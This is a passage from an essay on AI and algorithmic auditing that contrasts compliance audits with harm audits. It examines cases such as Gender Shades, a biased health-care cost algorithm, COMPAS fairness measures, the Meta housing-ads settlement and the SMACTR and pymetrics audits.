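Writing rules takes longer than building systems. The EU's AI Act depends on harmonised standards to turn its general requirements into something auditors can check, and the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards. In September 2025 Verma and colleagues wrote that this work was still under way, and complained that auditors could not easily apply the abstract principles in existing regulations. By August 2026 the EU had agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems while the standards and guidance were completed.

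Broad legal duties go out of date much more slowly than technical standards. In 2021 Washington, D.C. considered a bill that would have applied the protections of its 1977 human rights law to algorithms and required businesses to audit themselves for discrimination. Goodman and Tréhu think self-audits might be enough for discrimination, because the law is already clear, but not for harms that people understand less well. The objection that rules lag is therefore strongest for new kinds of systems and harms.

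A related complaint is that regulated companies help to write the rules. Terzis and colleagues recount that the accountants Deloitte and Waterhouse co-wrote Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868, which required a form of double-entry accounting in which their firms specialised. Both firms then became major railway auditors. The AI Now Institute thinks technology companies are in a similar position today. Microsoft, Google and others have published their own audit tools, and industry representatives have supported voluntary frameworks while telling the US Congress that binding rules are premature.

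Industry doesn't always get its way, however. Google and Booking.com objected when the EU proposed that platform auditors give a "reasonable level of assurance", the stronger of the two kinds that accountants offer. Booking.com argued that other sectors generally reserve this level for highly quantitative subjects. The EU kept the requirement in the final rules, but it also added a sentence confirming that a platform's financial auditor may do this work, which suited the big accounting firms. Outsiders can trace this kind of influence because the EU held a public consultation, but they can't see what a hired harm auditor and a client agree in private about which harms to examine, so moving from conformity to harm would not solve the problem.

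The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can certify an objective that was wrong from the start. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, begin with an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs instead of medical need, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of its predictions could have passed it. They call the wider risk "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor confirms that the system hits the target. The audit then gives the original choice added authority with the public.

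Their remedy is a "power test", which consists of four questions for any audit of a system with serious consequences:

1. Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and what measures did they use as stand-ins for the real goal?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and could a public body change supplier or shut the system down?
3. Who receives the benefits and savings, and who bears the errors and the work of appealing against them?
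4. Who can contest a decision and reach a human with the authority to correct it?

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that the auditor expose the objective as a policy choice and identify who was responsible for it, without overruling anyone. One objection is that auditors should assess systems and leave public policy to others. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors shouldn't replace legislators or courts, but they point out that the objective is already a policy choice and that treating it as a technical specification only protects it from scrutiny.

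This answers the objection but weakens the test. An auditor who may only record an objective can't fail a system for having a bad one. The health systems could have answered the first question by saying that cost was a convenient stand-in for need, and many readers would have accepted that. Only data on how sick the patients were showed the problem. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want to build their questions into standard templates and existing conformity procedures, where companies could learn to give routine answers. But their underlying point still holds, because checking a system against a specification can't establish whether the specification is good.

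### The case for looking for harm

The main argument for harm audits is that they can find harms that no written rule covers. Asked about transgender and intersex people, Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of the hiring-test company pymetrics, told Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini that the law didn't require his clients to check for unequal effects on very small groups. He added that samples of such groups are often too small to analyse. A conformity auditor could therefore leave these people out, but a harm auditor could interview ten of them. Members of the public sometimes find a fault first. Twitter users noticed bias in the way the site cropped photographs, and the company later offered cash prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate more.

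Harm auditors miss things too. Ten interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The argument holds as a claim about finding problems, but a harm auditor who wants to claim more than that a problem exists will need measurements.

Harm audits can also give affected people a voice. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing company Parity, called the data "almost the least interesting thing" an audit yields, because the harm arises in social situations that only users can explain. But listening to users has limited value if nobody has to act on what they say. An audit lead at a social media company recalled plenty of "feel-good moments" and sticky notes in design workshops, and perhaps a couple of small product changes, but no case where this had changed a model or its data. The AI Now Institute adds that people may mistake such participation for democratic control, and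 that it then helps a company resist regulation. The argument for giving affected people a voice therefore holds only if they have some power over the result. Ragnedda and Ruiu would let them influence a system's objectives before it is deployed.

The AI Now Institute's 2023 critique of audits contains the most forceful case on the other side. One objection is that the criteria are vague: "Which harms count and how are they being defined?" The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large platforms to consider "systemic risks" to fundamental rights. This could support a very thorough audit, but it also lets whoever does the audit concentrate on the issues that least threaten their own interests. The institute contrasts such audits with regulators' inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithm. Investigators there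 had the narrow objective of finding out whether the company had violated a clearly stated standard of harm. In such cases, regulators typically also had other evidence, including testimony from executives.

The contrast is a stronger argument against open-ended mandates than against harm audits as such, because a harm auditor can specify a group, an outcome and a measure before collecting any data. The two aims come about as close as they can to merging in the inspections the institute admires, which were conformity audits that checked for violations of a ban on a particular harm.

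Findings of harm are also hard to enforce when no law obliges the company to respond. Facebook's civil rights auditors called some of the company's decisions about posts by Donald Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but said that Facebook would not adopt all of them. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, described the recommendations as "a road map without a vehicle" unless the company acted on them. But a company that fails a voluntary standard can ignore the result just as easily, and a legislature can require companies to respond to findings of harm as well as to breaches.

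The institute also objects that when audits depend on outside researchers or on the communities a system harms, the burden falls on those with the fewest resources. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of AI Now, told Costanza-Chock and her co-authors that consulting people properly often means "taking the train down there, and sitting with folks". Companies could pay for this, but auditors would then have a reason to please them, while volunteers soon run out of time. Public funding would avoid both problems if it were available. A conformity audit in which the company must assemble the evidence at least puts more of the burden on the company.

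The AI Now Institute applies the point about burdens to both narrow technical audits and broad social ones, and doesn't conclude from it that conformity audits are better. It argues that both kinds distract from firm legal limits on what companies may do. That is a reasonable fear about political priorities, but someone would still have to check whether companies respect those limits. Auditors would still be needed, though their work would change.

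### Audit-washing and the regress of mistrust

Audit-washing is possible because most people who hear that a system has passed an audit will never read the report. Goodman and Tréhu compare audit-washing to greenwashing and argue that a poor audit is meaningless at best, and at worst deflects attention from the harms it was supposed to reduce.

Privacy assessments are one of their examples. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a case with a company over privacy violations, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessors compare the programme with the company's own goals. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that Google had submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it several times. Some of those rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

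A harm audit can serve the same purpose. HireVue advertised that its hiring assessments had passed a civil rights audit, the one ORCAA carried out using its matrix of stakeholders and concerns. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

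Goodman and Tréhu recommend clear and preferably common standards as a protection. Such standards would have made HireVue's claim easier to evaluate, but they are not enough if they are narrow. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites recent studies of New York's hiring law that discuss how an audit can satisfy it while assessing bias incompletely.

The accounting scholar Michael Power identified a deeper problem in the 1990s, when audits were spreading through British public life. People who distrust an organisation send in auditors, but then they have to decide whether to trust the auditors. If they don't, they need someone to inspect the auditors, and then someone to inspect the inspectors. Power called this a "regress of mistrust". In a 1994 article for The Independent, he accepted that audits, often very demanding ones, were needed to prevent fraud and waste. But he objected that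 Britain had extended "a narrow conception of audit" until it displaced other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

More supervision only adds another body that the public must trust, such as the non-profit that US legislation created in 2002 to oversee audit procedures after the Enron accounting scandal. Publishing the evidence is better, because readers can repeat the work without trusting whoever did it. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and her co-authors that the journalist's organisation shares its methods, data and code with the audited company before publication, hoping that the company will find any mistakes. Publishing the evidence works best for calculations. Readers can recompute an impact ratio from the same data, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a harm is grave. Published conformity audits therefore have an advantage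 here, provided that their data are public too.

It is also unclear how seriously to take the regress. In *The audit society - second thoughts*, Power (2000) conceded that many of his claims about the growth of auditing needed more empirical support, and that researchers had not yet shown this growth to be more than a British phenomenon.

### What auditors said they check

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied what auditors do. After cataloguing the field, they interviewed ten leading figures and then ran an anonymous online survey in September and October 2021. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had worked on an audit of an AI system. The others were mostly researchers and advocates.

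Forty-six auditors answered a question about which parts of a system they assess:

| What the auditor assesses | Share of 46 auditors |
|---|---|
| How accurate, fair and statistically sound the system is | 78% |
| How good the training data are | 78% |
| Outcomes once the system is in use | 74% |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | 65% |
| Privacy, consent and security | 59% |
| The company's working environment and how its engineers build systems | 52% |
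| Channels for reporting harm or appealing against decisions | 52% |

Somewhat more auditors assess outcomes than assess compliance with legal requirements, but many do both. The percentages correspond to about 34 and 30 of the 46 people, so at least 18 must do both.

However, only 7% of auditors said they use a standardised framework and set of tools, and most build their own. An audit lead at a social media company said "there are literally no standards". Auditors can check a system against the law without a standardised framework, but two auditors may do so quite differently.

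Auditors also seem to pay less attention to harm than it first appears. Of the 46 auditors, 35% said they were unfamiliar with reports of harmful incidents or didn't use them, and another 30% considered them but didn't treat them as critical. Although 41% called it critical to involve the people most at risk, only two auditors linked to documentation of having done so. Confidentiality may have prevented some from sharing it. Part of the problem is access, since 18 of 43 auditors said they lacked the reports of harm that people file after a system's release.

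Auditors of every kind had trouble getting companies to act. Twenty-eight of the same 43 said the companies they audited would not commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that a company never made.

All 152 respondents could answer the policy questions. Almost all (95%) wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems, but they split almost evenly over whether it should define what an audit involves. Those in favour of a definition (47%) included O'Sullivan, who feared that disingenuous firms would otherwise rush in to sell empty audits. The other 53%, including O'Neil, preferred standards and guidelines without a specific definition. O'Neil worried that lawmakers would fix the meaning of an audit and that "then it'll be too narrow". These fears are compatible, and a law could lead to either outcome. Respondents also ranked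 official certificates for systems that pass an audit among their lowest priorities, which counts against the view that a pass is the main purpose of an audit.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend auditing for both compliance and harm. They want the law to require independent audits against clearly defined standards, because companies seldom volunteer and outsiders can't easily verify a claim that an audit took place. They also want auditors to consider real-world harm, with standard systems for reporting incidents and direct involvement of the people most at risk. They recommend this because auditors pay more attention to what they can count than to matters such as appeals, which only 46% examine, or protection for whistleblowers, which only 24% examine. A company can fail a defined standard, and incident reports can reveal harm that the standard omits. They also recommend telling people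 when an algorithm is making decisions about them, publishing the key findings of audits, and evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them.

### How far to trust the answers

The survey relies on auditors' own accounts, which are sometimes inconsistent. 74% said they assessed fairness for groups beyond those the law protects. But when asked which groups they covered, the only ones that more than half selected were age, race or ethnicity, and sex, all of which the law frequently protects. Outsiders can't resolve such discrepancies by reading the audits, because only four of the 43 auditors who were asked for a link gave one to any results.

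The sample is also small and probably skewed towards people who worry about harm. Of the 152 responses, 57 came from people in the catalogue and 95 came through public outreach, including the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that Buolamwini founded to campaign against harmful algorithms. Most of the auditors were American, and the survey didn't systematically include community groups that do their own audits. Above all, a survey of auditors can't show whether either kind of audit leaves people better off, because that requires examining the systems before and after an audit.

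The answers are also five years old, but a more recent review suggests that at least one part of the field still lacks standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) examines published documents about "system integration audits", which deal with the risks of a whole AI system and not just its components. Its figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's, which come from auditors' answers. More than half of the documents don't specify the auditor's role, and the review finds that the supposed audits don't systematically follow a standard. It concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits, and contrasts them with US aviation certification, where third-party auditors must complete set training in quality management.

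## What outside tests of deployed systems have found

Published tests of systems already in use are better evidence of what auditors find than survey answers, which show what auditors say they look for. The best-known tests are third-party audits that began with a suspicion that a system was failing a particular group. No rule specified what to measure, so the auditors had to choose a benchmark and defend it. Three such audits, published between 2016 and 2019, shaped the field. Their figures describe old versions of the systems, but people still argue about their benchmarks.

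### Error rates in face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify people in photographs as male or female. Earlier research had found face recognition less accurate for women and for Black people. The standard photo collections were a poor way to check this because most of the people in them had light skin (80% in one collection that the US government had released and 86% in another).

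The researchers therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their governments post official portraits that anyone may reuse. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers combined into a lighter and a darker group. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones.

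These are the error rates they measured in April and May 2017:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru judged each product by whether it worked about equally well for all four groups. They cited no law and set no limit on how large a gap could be. They hardly needed a limit, because a gap of 34 percentage points would exceed almost any. A harm auditor needs a precise limit mainly when the gaps are small.

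To check whether the pattern came from lower-quality photographs of the African members, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The photographs were well lit and showed people facing the camera, so the products would probably do worse on ordinary snapshots.

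The link to actual injury is weaker, because the researchers worried about police wrongly identifying suspects but tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task. A US government study of 189 algorithms later supported their concern. It found that when algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

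All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit's publication. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that naming companies puts pressure on them, but there are no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so we don't know how much they improved without being named.

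IBM's response shows how much scoring rules can affect a measured error rate. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers measured about 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The company also built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. As with Clearview's scraped photographs, an accuracy test would not have revealed the lack of consent.

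### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The algorithm Ragnedda and Ruiu use as an example of a wrong objective became notorious through an audit by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

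The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, covering 2013 to 2015, along with the insurance data used to calculate those scores and the patients' later costs and medical records. Outside auditors rarely get all of this data.

Their benchmark was that patients with the same score should be equally sick, whatever their race. They derived it from the algorithm's stated purpose of finding people with complex health needs. They measured sickness mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, and checked the result against laboratory values such as blood sugar.

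At the cutoff for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It predicted the following year's medical costs, and did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how sick they are.

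The health-care industry judged such algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The Society of Actuaries had used that measure to evaluate ten leading products, including this one. Because this was the profession's own benchmark, a more careful conformity audit would not have exposed the problem. This case is the section's clearest evidence that a conformity audit can't always replace a harm audit.

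The number of patients who lost out is harder to estimate. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically referred patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That best-known result describes an ideal that no working algorithm reached. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. A hospital that changed what its algorithm predicts could more realistically expect a gain of this size.

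Changing what the algorithm predicts also involves a trade-off. The patients ranked highest-risk by the new cost-predicting algorithm accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by predicted illness. The programme existed partly to save money, so Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice. Their benchmark is better if the programme is mainly for patients, but a hospital administrator might disagree.

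Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had instead picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. An experimental version that predicted a mix of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data, and the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include the improvement in a later product, so the reduction isn't evidence that any patient received better care.

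### COMPAS and the clash of fairness measures

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica described its methods in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, did not accept ProPublica's benchmark, whereas the manufacturer in the health-care case had accepted the one its auditors used.

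ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. The reporters kept those scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. Following Northpointe's guide, they defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk because, according to the guide, supervision agencies took more interest in such scores.

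The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

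COMPAS was biased by ProPublica's benchmark of equal error rates, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe's benchmark was predictive value, or how often defendants with a higher-risk rating go on to reoffend. Judges want that rating to mean the same for every defendant, and by this standard COMPAS treated the two groups about equally.

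Both sides could be right because the two groups had different rates of rearrest, or base rates. Here is an invented tool that treats two groups identically by Northpointe's measure:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 400 |
| Rated higher risk | 500 | 400 |
| Rated higher risk and arrested again | 350 | 280 |
| Rated higher risk and not arrested again | 150 | 120 |
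| Predictive value | 350 of 500, or 70% | 280 of 400, or 70% |
| False negative rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 120 of 400, or 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 120 of 600, or 20% |

A higher-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of those arrested again. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are one and a half times as likely as those in the other group to get a higher-risk rating. Group A has more people whom the tool correctly rates as higher risk, and because the ratings are equally likely to be correct in both groups, it also has more people wrongly rated as higher risk. It has fewer people who are not arrested again, so a larger share of them get the wrong rating.

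Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Suppose the vendor removed the inequality in false positives by lowering group A's rate to 20%, while keeping the predictive value at 70%. The tool would then miss a larger share of the people in group A who are arrested again, catching only 233 of 500, or 47%, compared with 70% in group B.

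Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

1. Among people in either group who get a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should turn out to reoffend.
2. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

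All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those conditions is nearly met. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

These proofs show only that some imbalance was unavoidable. They do not clear COMPAS, though they are sometimes taken to. If we put ProPublica's counts into Chouldechova's formula, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 72% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants, which raised the ratio. Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants lowered it. A more accurate tool might have had a smaller gap. In a random pair of defendants, COMPAS ranked the risks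 correctly about 64% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe described as satisfactory.

The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests, not crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the difference in arrests will exaggerate the difference in offending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall two-year rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

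How much an imbalance hurts people depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone who scores above a cutoff. If the penalty were 12 months longer, ProPublica's figures imply that among people who were never arrested again, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If a high score instead led to help, such as drug treatment, the same imbalance could favour Black defendants.

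A harm auditor therefore has to choose between ProPublica's benchmark, false positive rates, and Northpointe's, predictive value. For decisions about locking people up, false positive rates seem to be a better measure of who gets hurt, because they concern people who were detained, or risked detention, unnecessarily. Predictive value is a better measure of whether the product does what its seller promised. But a court that looked only at false positives would ignore the victims of people it wrongly released, so the choice can't be left to the statisticians on either side.

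### A test of grocery prices

Outside audits can be simple. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published a test of the US grocery delivery service Instacart. They asked 437 volunteers in four cities to look up the same items from the same shop at the same time. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. The prices came from experiments that retailers could run with Instacart's AI pricing software.

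The auditors' benchmark was that shoppers should see the same price for the same item at the same moment. They didn't need to know how the software worked or collect anyone's race or income. Because shoppers checked prices simultaneously, ordinary price changes during the day couldn't explain the differences. Instacart replied that it assigned the prices at random and didn't use personal data. If that is true, Instacart's experiments didn't single out any group, and people who paid more for one item may have paid less for another. The audit is strong evidence that prices varied, but weaker evidence that particular people were worse off over time. Later that month, Instacart announced that it would end the experiments.

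### How a finding of harm became a rule

Instacart could have ignored the finding or resumed the tests later. Meta has had less freedom over housing advertisements on Facebook. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice had brought under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. Birhane and colleagues credit audits by journalists at ProPublica and The Markup with directly inspiring legislative and regulatory action, including that settlement.

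Facebook's software could do harm by showing a housing advertisement mostly to people of one race or sex, even if the advertiser had not asked for this. In a settlement, Meta agreed to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed but a trivial sum for Meta. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a system to reduce the differences in who saw housing advertisements.

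The two sides needed a measure that would let an auditor check this. They compared the people eligible to see an advertisement, given the advertiser's choices, with the people who actually saw it. For example, if women made up half of the eligible audience and 58% of those who saw the advertisement, the difference would be eight percentage points.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the thresholds Meta had to meet by the end of that year. The difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when Meta compared the sexes, and for 81.0% when it compared estimated race and ethnicity. Meta had to report its results every four months, and a consulting firm, Guidehouse, had to verify them. A federal court was to oversee the settlement until June 2026.

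Guidehouse was therefore doing a conformity audit. The fixed thresholds made the finding enforceable but limited what it covered. Almost a fifth of the advertisements could exceed the limit for race without a breach. The measure also started from the advertiser's chosen audience, so an advertisement aimed at a mostly white area could reach a mostly white audience and still meet the target. The measure did not show whether more Black families found homes, which would take another harm audit to establish.

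### Which audits lead to consequences

Meta's settlement is unusual. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They looked for any resulting changes, from media coverage to fines and the withdrawal of a system. Few of the academic studies had an obvious effect at the time of publication. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, only 14% mentioned accountability in their abstracts.

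Journalists had the most impact. Their work contributed to the housing settlement and to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and public-interest lawyers also had successes, often in court. In Idaho, the ACLU obtained an injunction against cuts to welfare payments that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal group Foxglove helped to stop an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams and another that sorted visa applications.

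By contrast, Birhane and colleagues could seldom tell what audits by hired consultants had changed, partly because much of that work is confidential. HireVue, which ORCAA audited, did stop using facial analysis. But it announced changes only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, so the audit alone may not have prompted them.

Audits did better when the auditor named a company, identified a fault and said what should change, because such a report is harder to ignore than a general concern about bias. Birhane and colleagues also think that the choice of target, the work of discovering harms and the publicity afterwards matter more than the technical details of the test. They found that it was not decisive whether the auditor was internal or external, or whether the audit came before or after a system's release.

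This advice is useful, but the review's comparison between professions is unfair. Its academic audits came from a systematic search of conferences, while its journalistic ones came from two of the most prominent outlets. A random sample of news investigations would surely include many that changed nothing. The academic search also left out general science journals such as *Science*, where the health-care audit appeared. And a company that changes a product after an audit may have already been planning to do so.

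Checking for compliance can have consequences too, as auditing for harm does. The British data protection regulator, which mostly checks whether organisations follow the law, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Journalists can't impose fines, although they are free to investigate any harm they choose.

### The limits of outside testing

Access often determines which harms an outsider can study. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain why the health-care scores were biased because they knew what the algorithm predicted. Buolamwini and Gebru could only send photographs to the companies' products and record the results. They suspected that the training data contained too few faces like the ones the products misclassified, but couldn't check.

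Some auditors can't test the product itself, so they test a substitute. One audit of Proctorio, which monitors students during online exams, tested the open-source face detection software that the product relied on. A fault in the substitute is a good reason to investigate the product, but the product may not share it, because the company may have changed the software or added safeguards.

The samples are also narrow. Data from one Florida county and one hospital can't represent American courts and medicine, although the manufacturer's national data greatly strengthened the health-care finding. *Gender Shades* used only the labels "male" and "female", as the products it tested did, so it couldn't measure how they treated transgender people. Birhane and colleagues add that some harms are very hard to audit, such as surveillance discouraging people from speaking freely.

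An outside auditor can't compel a company to do anything. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can ignore external auditors, attack their methods or retaliate against them. The outside auditors who got results usually had help from a court, a regulator, the press or a company willing to cooperate. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm was willing to cooperate, but Obermeyer and colleagues caution that other developers may not be.

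## Case reports of audits against a company's own policy

A company that audits itself, or pays someone else to do it, usually supplies the benchmark, such as a list of AI principles or a specific promise to customers. Independent auditors choose their own. Most company audits stay confidential, so the public evidence consists of a few case reports. Two concern real hiring products, but the most detailed procedure comes from a paper that applies it only to invented clients.

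### An internal audit in five stages

In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published an auditing procedure called SMACTR, for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A company's own staff carry it out before the company releases a product, and their findings can lead the company to abandon the product.

The paper's example is an imaginary consulting firm, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients and has declared five principles: transparency, fairness, safety (including "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm), accountability and privacy. One of its two clients wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

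During scoping, the auditors establish what each product is for and which principles apply to it, and barely interact with the system itself. They write an ethical review with input from independent experts and marginalised groups. They also write a social impact assessment, which sets out how the product might change people's health, rights or communities and how severe the harm could be. The worst outcome is an excluded or dissatisfied customer for the photo booth, and a child's death or the break-up of a family for the screening tool.

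Mapping begins with a list of everyone in the company working on the product. The auditors interview these people and start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. This makes the company's principles more specific. Under the safety principle, the screening tool can fail by raising a false alarm, which adds to the staff's workload and may separate a family that could have recovered, or by missing a case, which may leave a child injured or dead. The smile detector can fail people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and people whose culture treats smiling more formally.

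Next, the auditors collect the documents the engineers should have produced and check them against a list. A datasheet records how a dataset was assembled and who is in it. A model card describes how a model was built and how well it works for different groups. The smile detector was trained on a real collection of celebrity photographs in which 78% of the people were 45 or younger, so the auditors have reason to test it on older customers.

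In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the failures happen. They show the smile detector pictures designed to confuse it. They give the screening tool a range of profiles and vary details that correlate with race or poverty, to see if it has learned a biased association. They then rate each risk high, medium or low, based on how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Both products also raise privacy concerns, because the screening tool uses children's records and the smile detector uses faces.

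Reflection ends in a decision. Company X could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on, and then approve the product. It might delay or cancel the screening tool.

SMACTR combines auditing for compliance with auditing for harm. Raji and colleagues define a risk as a failure to achieve one of the company's principles, which makes SMACTR a compliance audit, but in the social impact assessment auditors consider who could get hurt without referring to any rule. The two aims are easy to combine because the principles are so broad. If a company has promised to avoid harm, its auditors can treat almost any injury as a breach.

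The disadvantage of such a broad promise is that it sets no threshold for passing. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups, but offer no figure. They hope the field will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until it does, Company X's auditors, who work for the company that wants to sell the smile detector, would have to decide for themselves whether its performance gap was acceptable.

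The clients are invented, so the example can show how a principle leads to a test, but not whether real auditors would have thought of the same failures. The cancelled project is especially weak evidence, since Company X loses no real fee by turning the client away. Allegheny County's child welfare tool, one of the real cases behind the example, went into use. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warn that audits can become "simply acts of reputation management".

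### The pymetrics audit

The hiring company pymetrics made a promise that was much easier to test, to release only models that met the four-fifths rule on a test group. Applicants play 12 online games intended to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, a model compares their play with that of successful employees in the same role, typically 50 to 100 people. The test group consists of past players who have disclosed their sex and race, and pymetrics runs each model on it before release.

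Computer scientists from Northeastern University checked this promise in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), list the five questions they investigated:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could a client get a biased model through by supplying skewed data?
4. Do safeguards stop the company's staff from releasing a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
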